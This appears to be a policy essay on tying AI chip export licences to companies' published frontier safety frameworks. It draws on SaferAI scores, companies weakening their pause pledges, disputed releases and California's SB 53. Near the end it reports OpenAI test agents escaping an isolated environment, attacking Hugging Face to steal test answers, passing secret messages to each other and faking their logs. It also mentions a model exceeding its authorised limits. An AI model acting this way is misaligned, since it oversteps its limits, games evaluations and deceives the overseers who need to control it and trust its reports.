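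Pritchett and colleagues discuss a remedy called cash on delivery, in which a donor and a government agree on a measurable result, the government chooses its own methods, and the donor pays after an outsider has verified success. An exporter could likewise release chips in instalments as results are verified. But frameworks exist partly because safety is hard to measure, so instalments would suit narrower results, such as whether hired attackers can reach a model's weights.

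### When paper compliance is cheaper

The second stage of Coglianese and Lazer's model leads to a simple test. A company that cares only about expected cost prefers paper compliance when

R − P > q × w × L

A company that complies only on paper saves R − P, where R is the cost of real practice and P is the cost of producing the documents alone. It should expect a penalty of q × w × L, where q is the chance that the exporter detects paper compliance, w is the chance that the exporter then acts, and L is the company's loss if it does.

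Suppose real practice costs $40 million, the documents cost $2 million, and losing the chips would cost the company $500 million. These figures, and all those below, are invented. The company saves $38 million by producing only the documents. If the exporter always acts on what it finds, real practice is cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeds 38 ÷ 500, or 7.6%.

| Case | Saving from paper compliance | Loss (L) | Chance that exporter acts (w) | Detection chance needed (q) |
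|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing and safeguards | $38M | $500M | 1 | 7.6% |
| The same, with a reluctant exporter | $38M | $500M | 0.2 | 38% |
| The same as the first, with half the chips delivered | $38M | $250M | 1 | 15.2% |
| Framework also calls for a delay costing $300M | $338M | $500M | 1 | about 68% |
| The same delay, with a reluctant exporter | $338M | $500M | 0.2 | Impossible (338%) |

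In the first case, even a fairly weak inspector would be enough. In the second, much depends on the exporter's willingness to act. An exporting government wants sales and good relations with the buyer's country, and cutting off the chips also hurts the vendor and the data-centre operator. A very large penalty may therefore deter less than a smaller one that the exporter is more likely to impose. If the exporter would impose a $500 million loss only one time in ten, the expected loss is $50 million. If it would impose a $100 million suspension nine times in ten, the expected loss is $90 million.

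A company's loss from being cut off also shrinks as the vendor delivers the chips. It is smaller still for a company that can rent elsewhere, which faces only the extra cost and trouble of moving. Delivering the chips in instalments helps with the first problem but doesn't stop a company from renting elsewhere.

The condition is weakest when a framework calls for a halt or a long delay, which is also when following the framework matters most. Most of the time a framework calls for tests, reports and some security work, which cost little compared with the value of the chips. It calls for a halt or a long delay only when a model appears dangerous, and a company then saves the most by ignoring it. A company could follow its framework sincerely for years and still abandon it at that point, so its record in ordinary years is limited evidence of what it would do. A delay would also cost more if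 rivals not subject to the condition could release their models in the meantime.

The model leaves out false accusations. If the exporter wrongly accuses honest companies 5% of the time, the detection chance in the first case has to rise from 7.6% to 12.6%, because real practice then carries a risk too. Deterrence depends on the difference between how often the exporter catches paper compliance and how often it punishes honest work. An exporter that punished both equally often would give the company no reason to spend the extra $38 million.

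A more serious omission is that the company writes the framework and so has some control over R. It could respond to a credible threat by promising less. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that keep their own costs down, and a developer could set its capability thresholds so high that no model would cross them for years. It would then keep every promise without changing any decisions, which is still paper compliance. Better detection would not help, because there would be no breach to detect. The exporter would have to set minimum standards for what a framework contains.

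### How paper can become practice

The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker with fixed costs, but publishing a framework may change the company, even if its leaders only wanted the chips. The people who write the document, run the tests and answer the exporter's questions may come to care about the work and gain influence over decisions.

Meyer and Rowan provide some of the material for this argument. They write that people who commit themselves to an organisation's public face also commit to "making things work out backstage". They add that units that do well by outside standards gain power within the organisation, and that organisations without the expected structures face negligence claims that can be expensive. Coglianese and Lazer write that managers and employees are more likely to think their own organisation's rules reasonable, and so to follow them. They also suggest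 that a duty to plan can make managers attend to risks they would otherwise ignore.

Publishing a framework can also create legal exposure. If a large developer publishes one to satisfy an exporting government, California could enforce the commitments in it under state law.

Suppose, in the invented example, that $25 million of the $40 million goes on staff and tools the company has already paid for in order to write a credible framework. The company now saves only $13 million by ignoring the results, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 7.6% to 2.6%. With the $300 million delay, the chance needed falls only from about 68% to 63%. If the company has not yet paid for the staff and tools, but a broken promise would also bring $200 million in legal losses whenever the exporter acted, the chance needed in the delay case falls to about 48%. Having the staff in place makes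 ordinary compliance much more likely, but legal liability has more effect when the framework calls for something expensive.

Internal advocates could matter more than one would expect from these sums if they have the power to decide. Microsoft's written policy gives that power to the executives in charge of AI governance. A safety team that can only advise has much less influence when a delay would cost $300 million.

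Meyer and Rowan can also be read less hopefully. A team whose standing depends on how outsiders rate its documents has good reason to spend its time on the documents. The informal work Meyer and Rowan describe keeps operations running smoothly and avoids public embarrassment, which may have little to do with whether a model is safe. Companies can also cut a team as easily as they created it, and the four years of a normal chip licence may be too short for new staff to gain much influence. An exporter that wanted to encourage real practice could require each developer to name an official with authority to stop a release, and to report whenever someone overrules that official.

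## What published frameworks commit companies to

Few companies have promised to give an official the authority to stop a release. In the version of its framework that applied until February 2026, Anthropic gave a Responsible Scaling Officer a say, alongside the chief executive, in whether to train or release a model. Eight of the twelve companies with published frameworks mention no comparable role.

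Those findings come from SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management. Its review of the twelve frameworks, first published in December 2025, is probably the most detailed study of what they commit companies to.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Four researchers compared each framework with practices from older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, which safeguards it applies, and who is responsible. On each criterion, a company scores 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may". The researchers ignored system cards because a card may record a one-time test, while a framework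 is a standing commitment.

SaferAI scores companies on whether they state a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they will accept in each area they cover. Meta scored 75% on the criterion for stating it at least in words, the highest of the twelve companies, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it must strive to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Two other criteria require the tolerance in numbers. Meta scored 10% on one, for hoping to quantify risks in future, and 0% on the other. The three criteria count equally, so Meta averaged 28%. Its score fell to 22% because it also described no process for choosing its tolerance.

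That 22% counts for 35% of Meta's risk analysis score, which counts for a quarter of its total score of 21%. The original criterion therefore carries about 2.3% of the total weight, and Meta's 75% on it added 1.75 points to the total. No single sentence changes a score much, but a company could raise its score considerably by making many small edits, without any extra testing.

SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best passage from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

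| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company score | Score with every best passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Total | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The 54% is good evidence that companies could write much stronger frameworks now, since somebody has already published each passage. But a company could also get that score by copying the passages, which is the kind of mimicry Pritchett and colleagues warn about.

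SaferAI suggests that the gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI companies that lack them have probably chosen not to adopt them. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well, which would explain why even the best passages on risk analysis score so low. An exporter could therefore demand clear responsibilities and audits immediately, but if it demanded precise risk estimates, companies would probably submit poorly supported ones.

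The scores are better for comparing companies and topics than for judging whether any framework is adequate. SaferAI chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, and its researchers had to use judgement to decide between a score of 25% and one of 50%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

### Where companies keep their options open

Most companies hedge their promises to pause, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". No company scored above 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An exporter who thought that xAI should have paused would have to show that the risks were "unjustifiable", and even then the word "may" would not commit xAI to a shutdown.

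Executives usually keep the final decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can accept the remaining risk or decide without the group.

Some of this flexibility may be justified, because a company that fixes a threshold too early may guard against the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also noted in 2025 that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. But an exporter needs to predict what a company will do, and hedged promises make that difficult.

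Risk tolerances are even less developed. Every company scored below 25% on setting one. A complete tolerance would state both the size of a harm and the probability allowed, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company has published one, though OpenAI comes fairly close. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. An official couldn't tell from this definition whether OpenAI would release a model with a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-twenty chance of causing severe harm.

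Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%, because it places its framework under independent internal audit. SaferAI could not tell, however, whether the auditors examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews by an outsider but limited them to procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that a test report reached the right executive without assessing the quality of the test.

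All twelve companies scored zero on the item for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. This matters because an exporter without its own testers would depend on those evaluators, and a company that can edit their reports can remove the findings the exporter most needs.

### How other assessments compare

METR records which of nine common elements each company's framework contains, without grading them. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

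METR counts even brief or hedged commitments, so its results look much more encouraging than SaferAI's scores. Six companies have all nine elements, but SaferAI gave those six totals of only 18% to 34%. Nine companies say something about when they test, but SaferAI gave four of them (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) 10% or less for testing frequency because they do not commit to a regular schedule. An exporter using a checklist like METR's would approve both Microsoft and Anthropic, although Anthropic's SaferAI total is nearly twice Microsoft's.

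The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies take similar approaches but differ on the details. They set different risk levels, test at different intervals and leave different margins between a test result and the threshold. Some would delete a model's weights in the worst case, while others would only pause development.

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent grades in July 2026, after a year of many revisions to the frameworks. On safety frameworks alone, its reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They found the updated frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. SaferAI had found the same three gaps.

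This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers chose the grades. METR worked separately, and its count is compatible with SaferAI's scores after allowing for the difference in method. Together, the assessments are good evidence that nearly every company covers the expected topics but few make commitments an outsider could check.

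The Institute's grades would also make a poor condition for a chip licence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, largely because the reviewers considered Chinese regulation. An exporter that required a D- would accept companies with no framework to enforce.

### When a company weakens its framework

Companies can also change their frameworks after an exporter has approved them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out the protections required at each level of model capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before reaching that level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

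According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic mainly justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the change, also defended what the earlier versions had achieved. It said that Anthropic had put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, which showed that they were feasible, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

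The argument has some force. If Anthropic paused and its competitors did not, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence over how the technology developed. But competitors were also likely to continue in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the same argument would count against almost any burdensome commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of its reviewers described the retreat as moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

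Anthropic's reasoning is also an argument for a framework condition. If every large buyer of chips had to keep a promise to pause, a company that paused would lose less ground to its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together under verifiable terms. A chip condition could supply part of that coordination, but most of the companies concerned are American and would not need a licence. The condition would therefore require foreign developers to keep a promise that the leading American ones have given up.

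Other companies weakened their frameworks with less explanation. In February 2025, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The August version left out specific thresholds for cyber capabilities that an earlier draft had set. According to SaferAI, xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded those thresholds in July.

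Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, but made some older commitments less precise. The old threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". An official who only counted the risks covered would miss this loss of precision and think the framework had improved.

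A company can revise its framework without becoming less careful. It may have learned that a threshold measured the wrong thing, or simplified its public document while strengthening its internal rules. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, so an exporter could at least assess them. SaferAI found no comparable explanation for the xAI and Google DeepMind changes.

A company's obligations can also shrink without a revision to its framework. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a competitor released a model with the same dangerous capability, Meta could argue that its own model no longer met the threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy likewise allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones.

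A company can replace its framework several times during a single chip licence. If a four-year licence had been granted in September 2023 on the strength of Anthropic's first policy, Anthropic would have replaced that policy four times by the end of February 2026, with about nineteen months of the licence left. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", so officials have been warned that it may change.

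The exporter could write a short list of commitments into the licence itself and let the company revise the rest of its framework. Changing a listed commitment would then require the exporter's consent, whatever the company published on its website. The list would also settle which document counts when a company keeps two frameworks. This would be better than freezing the whole text for four years, which would also stop companies from correcting mistakes.

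### Whether detail is evidence of practice

SaferAI says it scored companies' published text rather than their conduct, so its scores will be too low for careful companies that publish little and too high for careless ones that publish a lot. The researchers write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also did not assess whether the processes were any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

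Even so, there are reasons to think detail is a good sign. A specific promise creates more legal exposure, and it is easier to tell when it has been broken, so a company that doesn't intend to keep its word has a reason to be vague. Some details would also be awkward to invent. Amazon spends nearly three pages on how it protects model weights, naming its encryption standards and key management service, which an inspector could check against the company's systems.

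But a company can cover one subject in detail and omit another. xAI describes the steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI, and SaferAI considers this the best published example of its kind, but xAI scored 0% on protecting its model weights. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This might mean that the leaders have something to learn from them, or that companies with less capable models can promise more because they expect to do less. SaferAI leaves the question of how the strength of a written framework relates to actual practice to future research.

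A framework condition would itself make detail less informative. Suppose that half of the companies applying for chips follow their frameworks. If 60% of these companies write detailed ones, compared with 30% of the companies that comply only on paper, then the chance that a company with a detailed framework follows it is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%

Now suppose the exporter requires detail, and the proportions rise to 95% and 90%. The chance falls to 51%, barely above the exporter's initial 50%. These numbers are invented, but the effect should occur whenever paper compliers can hire someone to write a good document. SaferAI similarly warns that its own scores might encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

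Detail is still worth requiring, because it makes a broken promise easier to detect. A ten-month gap between tests breaches a promise to test every three months, but an inspector can do little about the same gap if the company promised only to test "regularly". In the inequality for paper compliance, precise wording raises *q*, the chance that the exporter detects a company that ignores its framework.

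### A minimum text

Existing law provides only part of a minimum standard. The passage of California's Senate Bill 53 that METR reproduces requires a developer to describe its approach to defining and assessing thresholds, but doesn't require them to be measurable. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

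An exporter could base its requirements on commitments companies have already published, which would be hard to dismiss as impractical, and add the few that are missing.

| Commitment | Closest existing example | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| A named official who can stop a release | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The appointment, and any decision to overrule the official |
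| Tests at fixed intervals | Naver: every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Dated test records |
| A measurable threshold not yet reached | EU Code of Practice | The latest result against the threshold |
| A security standard for each threshold | Google DeepMind, which refers to levels set by the research organisation RAND | An inspection or attempted break-in |
| A yearly outside audit that covers the quality of tests | G42 and Anthropic promised yearly audits of compliance | The auditor's full report |
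| Freedom for outside testers to report what they find | None | The testers' contracts |

A threshold set far too high would still satisfy the third requirement. To prevent this, the exporter could ask when the developer expects to reach each threshold and require that it expect to reach at least one during the licence term. A developer that gave a false forecast would have to explain it if its next model crossed the threshold early.

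A promise to pause is the hardest commitment to include. An exporter that insisted on an unconditional promise would be demanding something four leading developers have weakened or abandoned, but if it allowed an exception for competition, a company could use that exception whenever it wanted. A narrower promise to hold back a release until safeguards pass a test would be easier to obtain, since nine of the twelve companies already have some version of it, but it would not cover a model that is dangerous to develop or use internally.

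The exporter could also require a company to notify it as soon as a model crosses a threshold. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities in this way. After a notification, officials could examine the results and withhold any unshipped chips, so they would not have to rely entirely on the company's willingness to pause.

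## What companies did when their frameworks applied

An exporter that learned a model had crossed a threshold would want to know how companies have responded in the past. Most of the useful cases date from August 2025 onwards. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each released a model that their own frameworks arguably required them to hold back or test again. OpenAI has also halted work on a model, restricted its cyber features and cancelled the release of its successor.

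### Disputed releases

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. Fortune (2026) describes these safeguards as measures to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI released the model without them. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

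OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, said the passage was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation creates a problem even if it is sincere, because a company has to decide what to do when a safeguard applies only to models with a certain capability and nobody can test reliably for that capability. OpenAI decided to release the model. The framework probably still had some effect, since OpenAI gave the model the higher rating and said that it had turned on matching safeguards, although OpenAI alone decided which safeguards to use.

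Google's case also depends on wording. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to evaluating a model again whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to release. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had run on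 Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, before Google announced that model.

Google's promise covers any material increase in performance, and this increase looks material. However, a score for abstract reasoning doesn't measure danger, and a reasoning mode can gain points by spending more computing power on each question. The spokesperson's statement doesn't make clear when the additional tests took place. If Google ran them before launch, it may have kept its promise without publishing the results, which would be the opposite of paper compliance. In that case, an exporter who relied on published reports would have judged Google too harshly.

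xAI's case is easier to judge because the company set a number. It published its first full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In it, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do.

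xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A result one point under the limit might mean that xAI trained the model until it passed. In that case the threshold did change what xAI did, though perhaps only how the model behaves on one benchmark. It might also be a coincidence.

The Midas Project argues for stricter rules, so it has some reason to present close calls as breaches. But OpenAI and xAI answered mainly by disputing what their frameworks meant, and only Google also disputed which model it had released. Each company interpreted its own rules, and each model was already on the market before anyone objected. An exporter could avoid some of these problems by stating in the licence who interprets disputed terms and whether the developer may release the model during a dispute.

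According to The Midas Project, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have forced the company to slow down while competitors carried on. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his account fits Coglianese and Lazer's warning that firms are less willing to study a risk when the findings could bring expensive duties.

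The Midas Project also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. A framework condition could give compute providers a financial reason to want a tenant to follow its framework, if they expected to lose their own chip supply when the tenant ignored it.

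### Releases that OpenAI held back

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex even though it had been unable to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. But in August, it paused some of its work on Astra because its tests could not rule out the Critical level. The pause was roughly what its framework prescribed.

The framework was largely the same in February and August, which suggests that something else contributed to the change. The most obvious candidate is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The stakes were also higher in August, because the question was whether Astra had reached the framework's top level. Given these differences, the two decisions cannot show how much the framework mattered by itself.

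In September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and began a restricted release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities. This restriction too matches the framework, but OpenAI may also have been responding to how Washington had reacted to similar models.

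In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. An unrestricted release of Astra might have led to a similar directive, so OpenAI had good reason to limit the model whatever its framework said. The June directive also shows that Washington can apply export controls directly to a model without first asking how the developer tested it.

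OpenAI's most expensive decision was probably to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A company complying only on paper would have had little reason to shelve a product over a test that nobody outside had seen.

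There are other explanations for this decision. Businesses don't want to buy an agent (a model that carries out tasks with limited human direction) that exceeds its instructions, so the test may have revealed a commercial defect as much as a danger. OpenAI was also under legal scrutiny. In August, 15 states had demanded answers about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California had opened its own investigation in September. If OpenAI had released a model it knew exceeded its limits and the model had then caused harm, the company would have struggled to defend itself.

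The cancelled release is therefore better evidence that OpenAI acts on its tests than that it acts on its framework. However, OpenAI may test its models as thoroughly as it does partly because it spent almost three years running a programme under the framework, and a company without such a programme might have had no result to act on. If so, the written framework did affect what the company did, but outsiders would need the internal record of the decision to confirm this.

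### California's law as a natural experiment

Laws that require frameworks are the closest thing to a trial of the framework condition. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes two of the condition's three parts, a published framework and incident reports. It also requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers have 15 days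 to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report safety risks.

Large developers must also send the Office, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. This duty is unusual because it covers models the public may never see. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that a large developer can be liable for materially false statements about compliance as well as for failing to publish or report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking these rules, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

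The law sets few standards for the framework. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since required outside evaluation in its own law.

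Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of California's law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. The law lets companies choose their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government the power to check it. They think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An exporter would need the same capacity and information.

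Companies responded most clearly by writing new documents. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The Midas Project describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Less than two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. California had no obvious grounds to object because the promise was not in the compliance framework. OpenAI added its own compliance document in May.

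A company can reasonably argue for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. If it risked a fine whenever it missed one of its own targets, it would set easier targets. A voluntary policy lets it promise more than the law requires and revise the promise as it learns. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom The Midas Project cites as a critic of more prescriptive rules, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

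The stronger commitments ended up in the document without legal force. An exporter who accepted "the framework required by law" might receive the weaker document. An auditor could accurately report full compliance with a document that promises little, and the exporter would learn almost nothing. Anthropic supported SB 53 and had the strongest framework in SaferAI's comparison, so it seems unlikely that only reluctant companies would split their commitments this way.

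A change in companies' conduct after January cannot simply be credited to SB 53. The law covers most leading American developers at once, which leaves no good comparison group, and these companies already had frameworks. Their models also became much more capable during 2026, and the Hugging Face intrusion would have made them more careful with or without the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

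SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with what a chip condition could threaten. In the incentive model's invented example, a company saved $38 million by complying only on paper. Even if California detected and punished every violation, it would have to prove 39 of them at the maximum fine before following the framework in practice became cheaper. When The Midas Project wrote about the law, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If companies ignored SB 53, that would be weak evidence of how they would respond to losing their chips. The law is better evidence of how companies write documents for a legal reader.

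The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, more than the $500 million chip loss in the invented example. Real practice would then be cheaper than paper compliance if the Commission detected paper compliance about 6% of the time and were certain to act on what it found.

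CSIS finds that the European rules also cover more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for little more than three months, so it is too early to tell whether they have changed how companies test or release models.

### Whether anyone has paid a penalty

As of mid-November 2026, no authority appears to have publicly fined a company for breaking its frontier safety framework. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework, but no public penalty seems to have followed. The European Commission also does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under its new powers.

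The closest thing to enforcement is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither claim depends on SB 53. Bonta may have avoided that law because, as state officials had already said, the intrusion into Hugging Face did not qualify as a reportable incident.

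California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, while assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. This is close to an accusation of paper compliance. It also supports the argument that a published promise creates legal exposure, since a company can mislead people only if it has told them something. But the state didn't need a framework law to bring the claim and could have relied on ordinary statements on the company's website.

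OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found in their own models (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the fines would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

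Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two possible benefits in the case, a court order and a fuller account of what happened, which could emerge from pretrial disclosure. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, adds that the fuller account depends on the two sides not settling first. The internal records would be more useful than the fine for studying paper compliance, because they could show whether anyone at OpenAI consulted the framework before continuing with the tests.

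### Two intrusions and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. About 700 of its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Some left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

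The attack seems to be what incident reporting is for, but it did not trigger a report under SB 53. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". The law's critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, the definition covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

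Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face. The closest match to a reportable incident was deception, since the agents had falsified their logs, but they did so during a test. The developer lost control of hundreds of agents but had no duty to tell the state, because they escaped during a test and attacked a company that stores code and data. An attack on a hospital might have been reportable.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, published a report on 26 August, and let outside investigators examine a limited part of what had happened. The disclosure suggests that a company will sometimes report without a legal duty, especially when the victim already knows. Hugging Face had identified an intrusion before OpenAI understood its own part in it, so OpenAI would have found it hard to say nothing.

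State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He is defending his own bill, and nobody can test his claim now. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after companies including OpenAI opposed it. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Unlike SB 53, it would also have placed duties on the companies that supply computing power, which made it closer to a framework condition on chips.

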